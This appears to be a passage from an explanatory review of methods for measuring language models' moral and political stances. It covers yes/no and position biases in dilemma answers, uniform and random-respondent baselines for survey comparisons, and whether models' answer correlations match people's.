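Both z and b range from −1 to 1. A positive z means the model supports the action, and a negative b means it tends towards "no". In this invented example, z is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10 and b is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50.

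The model answers "no" 70% of the time when asked whether it approves of stealing, and 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes stealing. Together, these results suggest that it leans slightly towards supporting stealing and has a strong tendency to answer "no". A model with the same z but without that tendency would support stealing 55% of the time on both questions. The "approve" question alone would suggest that the model rejects stealing.

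The bias b also gives the overall share of "yes" answers, which is (1 + b) / 2. A model that treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites answers "yes" to half of the questions overall, whether its answers favour or condemn stealing. The model in the example answers "yes" to 30% of the "approve" questions and 20% of the "oppose" questions, or 25% overall.

Huang estimates these probabilities from sampled answers and does not read them from the model's output directly. The formulas work for token probabilities too.

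### Evidence that the form of the answer matters

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were biased towards answering "no", so their verdicts depended on which course of action "yes" stood for. People showed no such bias. Collecting hundreds of answers to each question did not remove the models' bias. The models also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas. The technology news site 404 Media reports that the paper traces the yes-no bias to companies' efforts to make their chatbots behave well, which may introduce or amplify it.

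The form of the answer can also make a model appear to have a moral preference that it doesn't have. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) had models choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" to decide who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail, and concluded that most models shared some human priorities, such as saving more lives. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with a small Llama 2 model. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's nine measured preferences reversed.

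The reversal came from a flaw in how the original study generated its scenarios. Case 1 spared the larger group in about three quarters of the scenarios that set a larger group against a smaller one, and it spared the men in about three quarters of those that set men against women. A respondent that always picked Case 1 would therefore seem to value larger groups and men, while one that always picked Case 2 would seem to value smaller groups and women. Llama 2 picked Case 1 more often than Case 2, but when the options were labelled with letters, almost all its valid answers were (B), so its apparent values reversed.

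Oh and Demberg generated new cases in which either option was equally likely to spare each kind of person. They then tested 16 versions of the prompt, with changes as small as a different separator between the instructions and the cases. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, changed 20% of its answers when letters replaced the case numbers. It gave the same answer in all 16 versions for only 12.6% of cases, though this is a demanding standard because one different answer is enough to fail it. Its most consistent preferences were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets.

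Oh and Demberg also included a sanity check in which one option killed pedestrians and the other spared them. The 70-billion-parameter model chose to spare them almost every time, so it could follow the task. They conclude that such models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. The results also fit a more modest explanation, that labels and order decide the answer when a model has little preference between the options.

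People's survey answers depend on the form of the question too. They tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of a list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such biases, using 2,578 pairs of questions. No model showed the human pattern for all five. Every model's answers also changed significantly after harmless alterations such as typos, which people ignore. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than base models to the changes that sway people, but more to the typos. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so these details may not apply to current ones. Still, methods that correct for human survey habits may not correct for a model's.

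*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five newer models share the human tendency to agree, using classification tasks on legal texts. The neutral question was whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. In English, turning the neutral question into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers for the second option ("void" in this example) by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

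The published counts do not support this conclusion for the "disagree" questions. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to these questions with how often the model had chosen "void", although "no" here means that the clause is valid. Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this problem. In English, Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions. Its overall rate of 65% gives a b of 0.30 towards "yes". Three of the other models answered "yes" 60% to 64% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. The wording clearly affected the answers, but the increase in "no" after the neutral question could also mean that the neutral question favoured the option it listed first.

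Many researchers still use a single format, sometimes for a good reason. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude the same questions that people had answered, so that the answers would be comparable, and examined order and label effects only in supplementary tests. But even when the task is identical, the results are not comparable if the format biases models in a direction in which it doesn't bias people.

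### Testing the same dilemmas in many forms

Huang examined what makes up the bias that Cheung and colleagues found, using 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each, an action with better overall consequences conflicts with a moral rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several settings for how much they reason before answering. The resulting 23 configurations produced 1,353,104 answers. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas involving a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

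The study measures each model's view of a dilemma in three ways. The model rates how acceptable the action is, chooses between two labelled answers, and states in its own words what it would do.

The ratings come from 24 versions of the question, which vary the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, the wording (three options), and whether the model rates the action or its alternative. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the action minus that of its alternative, with both converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so θ ranges from −1 to 1. If a model rates stealing the medicine 7 out of 10 and leaving it 4 out of 10, θ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

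The ratings were fairly consistent. The typical spread of θ across versions was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, while each configuration's highest and lowest average ratings for different dilemmas differed by at least 1.35. Each rating came from a separate conversation, so a model could not repeat an earlier number. In the median configuration, about 90% of the spread came from differences between versions and 10% from repeating the same version. In 40% of cases, a model gave the same rating every time it saw the same version. Repeating one version many times can therefore produce a very precise result that another version would contradict.

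### Separating the word from its position

In "Answer yes or no", the word "no" also comes last. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, Huang asked both the "approve" and the "oppose" questions with the options in both orders. The average of b over the two orders is the effect of the word, because each word comes last equally often. Half the difference between the two values of b is the effect of position.

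Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had the most extreme result. Without reasoning, its bias in the usual order was −0.91, meaning it answered "yes" to only 4.5% of the questions. The word accounted for −0.70 of this bias and the position for −0.21.

| Order of the options | Pull of the word | Pull of the last position | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.91 |
| "no or yes" | −0.70 | +0.21 | −0.49 |

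Putting "yes" last reduces the bias towards "no" because the effect of position partly offsets the effect of the word, but the model still outputs "yes" only about a quarter of the time. Alternating the order would remove the effect of position from the average but leave most of the bias.

The exact figures are uncertain because the study's program often couldn't read Sonnet 4.5's answers. Huang used only sets with readable answers to both questions in both orders, which left 43% of the planned sets for this model. All 18 dilemmas contributed to the result.

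Only some models are biased towards "no". Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −0.74, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.01. A correction fitted to one model could therefore introduce a bias in another.

Someone who is undecided about stealing the medicine could honestly answer "no" twice, because they neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang accepts that forced-choice answers cannot fully rule this out, but gives three reasons to doubt that indecision explains the results. Models nearly always chose a course of action when they could answer in their own words. GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings put it close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, had almost no bias towards "no". Bias towards "no" also shrank when other labels replaced "yes" and "no", although an undecided respondent should still choose whichever label means "no".

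### Separating the word from the verdict

Reversing the question and the order can't distinguish a bias towards the word "no" from a tendency to reject whatever the question asks about, because "no" always expresses a negative verdict. Huang separated the two by replacing the words with arbitrary labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and swapping the meanings of the letters in half of the prompts. With two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two orders, each question has eight versions.

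Averaging over the eight versions cancels any preference for a letter or a position. It also cancels the model's stance, because a model that supports the action answers "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose". The average therefore measures the model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question.

For Sonnet 4.5, this verdict pull was 0.04 with letters and −0.13 with the digits 1 and 2, compared with −0.70 for the word "no". Both results suggest that most of the pull came from the word itself, though the result with letters comes from only 11 dilemmas, again because of unreadable answers. With letters, the model preferred one letter over the other by about 0.40.

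GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's newer models, shows why this extra step is useful. Without reasoning, it looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a bias of −0.08 and a word pull of −0.03 after balancing the order. With letters, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It chose the letter that meant "yes" about 71% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and questions about opposing. The pull was similar with digits (0.38) and with plus and minus signs (0.39). In the ordinary questions, a pull towards the word "no" could have cancelled the pull towards an affirmative verdict, which would explain why the balanced yes-or-no check did not detect it.

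Luna's affirmative pull was real for the original questions, but it isn't evidence that Luna affirms whatever a question asks. "Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites for the model, so Huang repeated the test with two questions about opposite actions, closer to the design that Cheung and colleagues used. In the medicine example, one question might ask whether to steal the medicine and the other whether to leave it. With these questions, Luna's affirmative pull with letters fell from 0.42 to 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study. A pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" also appeared, where there had been almost none.

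Changing the questions in this way strengthened the bias towards "no" in the two Claude models tested, both without reasoning. It grew from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5, so the word "oppose" was not responsible for their bias.

An earlier version of Huang's study, with fewer models, found almost no verdict pull in any of the leading models. In the larger study, the pull was greatest in some of the newest models, so a check that was sufficient for one generation of models may miss a bias in the next.

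### Why a small average can hide a large bias

The answer format affects a model's choice most when the model gives the options similar probabilities. If it gives nearly all the probability to stealing the medicine, it may choose that option however the question is put. A study that used only clear cases could therefore find almost no bias in a model whose answers to difficult cases change easily with the format.

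Huang describes this with two numbers for each model. Susceptibility, m, is how far a change of form shifts the model's effective stance. Decisiveness, s, determines how sharply its answers change from "against" to "for" as its stance increases, and a smaller s means a more decisive model. The formulas are:

p+ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p− = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose a model has m = −0.3 and s = 0.2. The table shows its answers to an even dilemma, a fairly clear one and a very clear one.

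| Stance from ratings, θ | p+ | p− | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but the bias almost disappears as the stance becomes stronger. Balancing the question gives the right direction, but a strong bias can still lower z and make a real preference look weaker than it is. For example, if θ is 0.1 and s is 0.2, z is 0.24 without bias but only 0.15 with m = −0.3.

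The configurations with a small average bias differed greatly. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had an estimated susceptibility of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for this model, so a strong bias would probably have shown up. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests that its clear preferences conceal two large biases, one towards "no" and one towards the option printed first. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data put only loose limits on its susceptibility.

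Decisiveness should not be confused with the temperature setting. Every model ran at a temperature of 1, but s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

The link between bias and indecision is plausible, because people are also less affected by a question's form when they are confident. But Tjuatja and colleagues did not find this pattern in the older models they tested. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers varied, whereas Huang uses ratings that are separate from the yes-or-no answers.

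Huang also tested whether the two numbers could predict results for new dilemmas. For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, Huang fixed the predictions for ten new dilemmas before examining the yes-or-no answers. The predicted average word pull was −0.44 and the measured average was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming the same average as in the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The formulas help explain why an average is small, but there is little evidence so far that they can replace testing a model on the dilemmas of interest.

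### What reasoning changes

Models that reasoned before answering often had smaller biases. In comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning, the overall bias moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of bias. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the pull of position from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the pull of the word. For GPT-5.4-mini, the overall bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little reasoning, then fell to 0.11 with more. Luna's overall bias hardly changed, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, even though its pull towards an affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22. The overall figure alone would therefore miss this effect of reasoning.

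Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of questions. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven. A study that reports only the setting could attribute an effect, or the lack of one, to reasoning when almost no reasoning took place. Huang recommends reporting how much reasoning the model used.

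### Ratings, balanced answers and free text

If answer words and labels cause the bias, removing them is one remedy. Huang asked the models to state in their own words the one course of action they would take, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. Two other language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then separately recorded which action, if any, the model had chosen in each answer.

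The models could have avoided the choice but rarely did. Both judges found that the model had committed to an action in 97.5% of 23,035 answers from 21 configurations. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and they disagreed only about whether the model had made a choice, never about which action it had chosen. Reversing the order of the options given to the judges changed none of the recorded choices.

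This procedure also solves a problem with forced choices, which count every answer as support for one side. A judge can record that a model has not chosen. In a check of 120 difficult cases, Huang nearly always agreed with the judges about which action a model had chosen, but agreed less often about whether it had chosen one at all. The share of undecided answers is therefore less reliable than the record of which action was chosen in the others.

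The three measures gave similar results. For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text choices across the dilemmas with the ratings and with the balanced yes-or-no answers, and the median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. A shared bias from the form of the response is unlikely to explain this agreement, because ratings don't use "yes" or "no", balanced questions cancel much of the bias towards either word, and free text has no fixed answers.

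This is good evidence that the models have stances on these dilemmas. The correlations mainly concern which actions a model supports more than others, so they are weaker evidence that it supports or opposes a particular action.

A large moral disagreement also remained after the controls. In one dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash gave the sacrificial action a θ of 0.99, while the average for the leading models was −0.67. Its ratings stayed consistent when the scale was reversed, it argued for this position before giving a rating, and it chose the same action in free text. A fault in the answer format would not explain all of these results. Huang's comparison of the models' stated reasons suggests that Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to overall consequences, while the others gave more weight to the moral rule.

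### Limits of the results

Huang's results come from 20 dilemmas with fixed text, which the models may have seen in training. The study tests whether a model's stance stays the same when the question format changes, but not when the story changes. The main comparisons use at most 18 dilemmas, so their statistical intervals are somewhat too narrow. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. This matters little for a bias of −0.70, but a good deal for one of −0.05.

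The study does not correct its displayed intervals for the many comparisons it makes. Of the 276 estimates of bias in its main results, 139 have intervals that exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about 14, so some response-form bias is beyond serious doubt. After correcting for multiple comparisons and excluding very small effects, the study still found at least one bias in 20 of the 23 configurations.

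Huang also cautions against comparing the size of θ between models, because a rating of 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing for each of them. Nor do consistent ratings establish that a model is morally competent. Finally, companies can change the models they host, and when Luna received identical prompts 3 to 14 days apart in the study, about 14% of its answers were different.

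## Comparison with a respondent that ignores the question

Balancing the order, labels and wording of a question removes some false signals from a model's answers. Many studies then calculate how similar the model's answers are to those of various groups of people, and conclude that the model is closest to, for example, liberals or Americans.

A similarity of 0.68 out of 1 between a model and a group means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a uniform respondent, which gives every option the same probability whatever the question. If it also scores 0.68, the model's score is no evidence that the model and the group share any views.

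### How even answers produce an apparent alignment

Suppose a model gives the three options of a question probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. We can measure its distance from a group of people by adding up the differences between their answers and halving the total:

distance = ½ × sum of |P(option, model) − P(option, group)|

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Distance from the model | Distance from a uniform respondent |
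|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| Group Y | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.467 |

The model's distance from each group depends almost entirely on how evenly that group is divided, so it would be the same whatever the question was about. The model still appears to be much closer to group X, and if group X were political moderates, a study could mistakenly report that the model is moderate.

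One remedy is to express the model's distance as a share of the uniform respondent's. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a test of how well models predict people's answers, use this formula:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from model / distance from uniform respondent)

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform respondent scores 0, and a model that does worse than the uniform respondent gets a negative score. The model in the example scores 4 for group X and 1 for group Y, so the apparent alignment with group X almost disappears.

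### Poll answers compared with national populations

The best-known international comparison of this kind is by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They then compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters with the share of people in each country who chose each option.

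Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions a country's respondents answered. The distance compares each set of answers, P and Q, with their average, M:

distance = √(½ × sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q log₂(Q/M))

It is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

Durmus and colleagues found that Claude's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They describe this as a potential bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and suggest that it probably comes from training mostly on English text and English-language feedback. When asked how someone from a particular country would answer, Claude gave answers closer to that country's. Translating the questions did not reliably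 have this effect.

The researchers acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement within the country. They also warn that the surveys have limited construct validity for language models, meaning the questions may not measure in a model what they measure in people. To check whether the order of the options caused the results, they shuffled the options while keeping the letters in place, and report that their "primary conclusions remained largely the same".

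The shuffling check is useful, but it can't rule out the problem in the example above. A uniform respondent gets the same similarity scores in any order, so it would pass the check.

### Scoring the uniform respondent

Pikuliak added the missing baseline, a uniform respondent, and found that its average similarity was 0.664, compared with 0.659 for Claude. It was closer than Claude to the population in 53.8% of the countries, and the two scores were nearly the same for most Western countries. Durmus and colleagues had published neither their code nor Claude's individual answers, so Pikuliak had to rely on the scores for each country and may have handled some details differently.

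Claude's similarity scores were no better than the uniform respondent's, but Pikuliak says this doesn't mean that Claude answered at random. The average number of options per question ranges from 3.8 for Uzbekistan to 7.6 for Denmark. The uniform respondent's similarity falls as the number of options rises, and Claude's would too if it were guessing, but it doesn't.

One question in the study, on whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, suggests how this can happen. Claude gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The table shows the study's measure for this question, counting everyone who did not choose the economy as choosing democracy.

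| Country | People choosing the economy | Similarity to Claude | Similarity to a uniform respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The uniform respondent scores better than Claude in all three countries because the measure penalises Claude for being nearly certain when people disagree. It would penalise an individual American with firm views for the same reason. Scoring worse than a uniform respondent is therefore strong evidence that a model does not reproduce a population's spread of opinion, but weak evidence that it has no opinions.

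The order of the countries can still be informative. On this question, Claude is closest to the United States, while the uniform respondent is closest to Turkey. Since a respondent with no views also produces a ranking, a claim that a model leans towards the West should rest on how the model's ranking differs from the uniform respondent's.

Other features of the data make the ranking hard to interpret. The set of questions differed by country, with 1,129 for Germany and only 119 for Belgium. Claude also tended to be less similar to countries where people often chose "not too important" (a correlation of −0.62) and more similar to those where people often chose "major threat" (0.56). Pikuliak offers two explanations for the second correlation. Claude may choose "major threat" regardless of the question, in which case the score does not measure a political opinion. Or the polls may mostly cover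 threats that worry people in the West and leave out questions on which Claude might side with other countries.

Pikuliak also found scores for a second model, labelled "Helpful", in the file behind the study's online charts. This model beat both Claude and the uniform respondent in every country. The ten countries it was most similar to included the United States and the United Kingdom, but also South Africa, Ethiopia, Mali, Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. Sweden, New Zealand, Belgium and Denmark were in the bottom ten. Pikuliak suspects that this pattern is mostly noise. If so, a model's ranking of countries can be unreliable even when the model clearly beats the uniform respondent.

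### Census questions and the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the problem affects many models. They tested 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

People's answers are almost evenly split on some of these questions, such as the one about their sex, and very uneven on others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. The evenness of the models' answers varied far less from question to question. Among base models, it depended mainly on size, and larger models spread their probability more evenly.

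Much of the difference between models came from a preference for the letter "A". To measure it, the researchers presented the options in different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order:

A-bias = average P("A") − 1 / number of options

All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was especially strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspected that small models favour "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common first word, small models favoured "I" instead. Labelling the options with letters that are about equally common somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters, but made models favour certain positions in the list more strongly.

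To remove these effects, the researchers averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, whatever the options are. "Male" then gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.5 for each sex, the same as a uniform respondent's. If the model gave one answer a higher probability because of its content, that difference would remain after averaging.

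After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models' answers were less uniform, but generally no closer to the census. Models with more than 70 billion parameters were a partial exception, as instruction tuning moved their answers towards the census. Even GPT-4, the model most similar to people, was closer to the census than to a uniform respondent on only 6 of the 25 questions.

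Census questions are an odd test of a model's opinions because they ask about an unspecified person's sex, income or health insurance. A model with no information about the person could sensibly spread its probability evenly across the answers. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had used. After adjustment, all the models they tested on these polls were closer to a uniform respondent than to any demographic group or country. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost.

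The models also appeared most aligned with whichever groups had the most even answers, as in the example with groups X and Y. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were closest to lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic people, and that they represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the groups closest to the models have the most even answers among the income, political and religious groups in those polls. Widowed people and the over-65s have the least even answers among the marital status and age groups. They conclude that the alignment scores reflect differences between groups of people more than properties of the models.

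### Random answers on the Political Compass

A political quiz needs a different kind of baseline because it combines all the answers into one position on a map. A uniform respondent would get the same position, or nearly the same, every time. A random respondent, which picks one option per question, gets a different position on each attempt, and the spread of these positions shows how far from the centre a respondent can end up by chance.

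*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* used the Political Compass, a popular online quiz with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement. The quiz then scores them from −10 to 10 on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian).

The researchers tested 14 models and found them in all four quadrants of the map. On average, the models were 2.97 points from the centre on the social scale and 0.87 on the economic one. Models from the BERT family were generally more socially conservative than GPT models. The researchers also reworded the statements and the instructions, and described the results as moderately stable. They acknowledge that the quiz has an unclear scoring method, vague statements and a focus on Western politics.

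Pikuliak simulated 1,000 random respondents. The confidence region around one respondent's position, set at three standard deviations, often covered most of the other respondents and all four quadrants. Among the models in the study, Pikuliak could rule out random answers only for the social scores of a few, such as GPT-J, which scored more than 5. As with Claude, failing to rule out random answers doesn't show that the other models were guessing.

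The results are so uncertain because the quiz is short, with 19 statements for the economic scale and 43 for the social one. As a rough illustration, suppose the four answers to each statement are worth −10, −3.3, 3.3 and 10 points, and a respondent's score is the average. (The real quiz assigns its own points to each answer.)

| Scale | Statements | Standard deviation of random scores | Average distance of random scores from 0 | Average distance of the 14 models from 0 |
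|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 19 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Social | 43 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.97 |

On these assumptions, the models' economic scores are no further from the centre than chance would produce. A typical social score of 2.97 is within three standard deviations, so it would not count as unusual by Pikuliak's strict standard. But chance alone is unlikely to put 14 models that far from the centre on average, which suggests that at least some of the social scores were not random.

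A score that isn't random could still have nothing to do with politics. A respondent that agrees with everything is another useful baseline, because it gets a political score whenever a questionnaire has more statements from one side than the other. If 30 of the 43 social statements were conservative and 13 liberal, a respondent that strongly agreed with all of them would score 10 × (30 − 13) / 43, or about 4, on the authoritarian side.

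The strongest evidence that the quiz measures something political comes from *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. The researchers trained RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning text, and its quiz scores generally moved in the expected direction. After training on left-leaning Reddit forums, its social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, a change that random answers would rarely produce. Most other changes were much smaller. Training on news, for example, changed the social score by 0.64 on average.

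The study also tested whether the earlier training affected versions of RoBERTa that were then trained to detect hate speech and misinformation. The version first trained on left-leaning news scored 89.93 on hate speech against Black people, against 88.03 for the one first trained on right-leaning Reddit. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored slightly higher, 86.86 against 86.22. Left-leaning versions were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media than from left-leaning media, while right-leaning versions did the opposite.

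Pikuliak noticed that these results do not match the compass. The left-leaning news version and the right-leaning Reddit version behaved most differently on the two tasks, but the compass quiz placed both in the authoritarian left quadrant. We would want a measure of ideology to predict how the models behave elsewhere, but the quiz score failed to predict their behaviour on these tasks.

The mismatch is not conclusive, because the comparison involves only a few versions of one model and the differences in hate-speech detection are small. The detection tasks may also be poor measures of ideology, since a model trained on a lot of right-leaning text might simply recognise insults that are common there. Either way, the study does not establish that a model's position on the compass predicts how it will handle a political task.

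Pikuliak also doubts that the quiz would be valid for models even if it had many more questions. For example, the quiz counts attitudes to astrology and abstract art as political. These attitudes may correlate with certain political views among Americans, but nobody has shown that they do in language models.

### Whether answers fit together as people's do

The comparisons with populations so far treat each question separately. A model could match the average answer to every question and still combine its answers in ways that people don't. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduces a measure that detects this.

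Suppose half of a population agrees that religion should have a larger role in society, and half agrees that mothers of young children should stay at home. Among those who agree with the first statement, 60% agree with the second, which gives a correlation of 0.2. A model also agrees with each statement in half of its runs, but always with both or neither, so the correlation is 1. The model's averages are the same as the population's, even though its answers to the two statements are much more strongly correlated.

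Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and Libovický treated each conversation as one respondent. The self-correlation distance compares the correlations between all pairs of questions:

self-correlation distance = ‖correlations among model runs − correlations among people‖

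The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which combines the squared differences for all pairs into one number.

Libovický used the differences between countries as the baseline instead of a uniform respondent. The self-correlation distance between the human populations of any two countries in the study ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The distances between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1, so every model was further from people than any two of these populations were from each other.

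The model that came closest to Americans' average answers did not reproduce the correlations between their answers. When Mistral reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers at random, the mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, compared with 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. But Mistral's self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another overall, with a norm of 2.80 compared with about 1.66 for people.

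If a respondent ignored the questions and its answers were completely unrelated to each other, its distance from people would be at most the norm of people's own correlations, or about 1.66. Two of the eight combinations of model and prompt that Libovický tested with random sampling were further from Americans than this. EuroLLM's distance was 1.74 when it reasoned first, and Qwen 2.5's was 2.13 when it gave only a number. Their answers were correlated with each other, but these correlations were further from Americans' than zero correlations would have been.

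The measure is better suited to testing whether a model can stand in for a population than to testing whether it has an ideology. A model with one fixed set of views would give the same answers in every run, leaving no variation from which to calculate a correlation, however coherent its views were.

Libovický also found that the comparison with people depends on how researchers collect the answers. When Mistral reasoned first but always produced its most probable continuation, the difference from American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, far more than the difference between Germany and Iran. Stable estimates of the averages needed about 100 sampled runs, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten. A study that compares a model with a baseline should therefore collect enough answers to tell whether the gap between them exceeds the sampling error.

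### Newer models and harder baselines

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, opinion polls and economic games. They told each model which group of people had answered a question and asked it to predict the group's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 on the scale where a uniform respondent gets 0. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform respondent.

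The researchers used token probabilities for base models, the best of which scored 15.90. They asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages in words, because these were consistently more accurate than the models' token probabilities. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and made them worse where people are divided. This fits the example of democracy and the economy, where a model that puts nearly all the probability on one answer scores badly because many people chose the other.

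These results show that capable models can use the content of a question to predict people's answers, but not that the models share those answers.

A uniform respondent is also easy to beat when most people give the same answer. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared models with statistical methods that use other people's answers but not the text of the questions. Their data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 survey questions about work. They gave profiles of 100 of these employees to 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and had the models answer as each person would.

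The main baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model fitted to how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different questions correlate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each set of artificial answers from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched several features of the human data, including these two. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. A copula fitted only to employees outside the group of 100 scored 0.824, and one fitted to all the employees scored 0.927. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. None of the ten latest releases scored higher by that much.

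The study also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on an answer scale and generate no text. The probabilities, averaged over all the profiles, were much closer to people's overall answers than the same models' answers rounded to a single point. But each model's probabilities predicted individual people's answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

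The task was difficult partly because the profiles contained little useful information. Even a regression fitted to real people's profiles and answers improved on the answer frequencies by only 1.0%. The models therefore failed to beat the frequencies mainly because they mispredicted how employees answer in general, and much less because they missed differences between individuals.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored a second sample of 100 real people, which did worse than the best language models. Samples of this size are evidently too small for the score to show whether a model resembles the workforce more or less closely than real employees do.

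## Whether the model's written answers match its probabilities

People who use a chatbot read its answers and never see its probabilities. A score based on probabilities can beat every baseline and still misdescribe the model if the model's written answers don't match the score.

To check whether a model's written answers match its probabilities, a researcher gives it a multiple-choice question and records which answer letter is most probable as the first token of the reply. The model then writes its full reply, and a person or a classifier records which option, if any, the model chose. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two results differ.

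### How a model can favour "A" and write something else

An instruction-tuned model often starts its reply with something other than an answer letter. Suppose a model's replies to a three-option question about immigration begin as follows.

| First token | Probability | How the reply continues |
|---|---|---|
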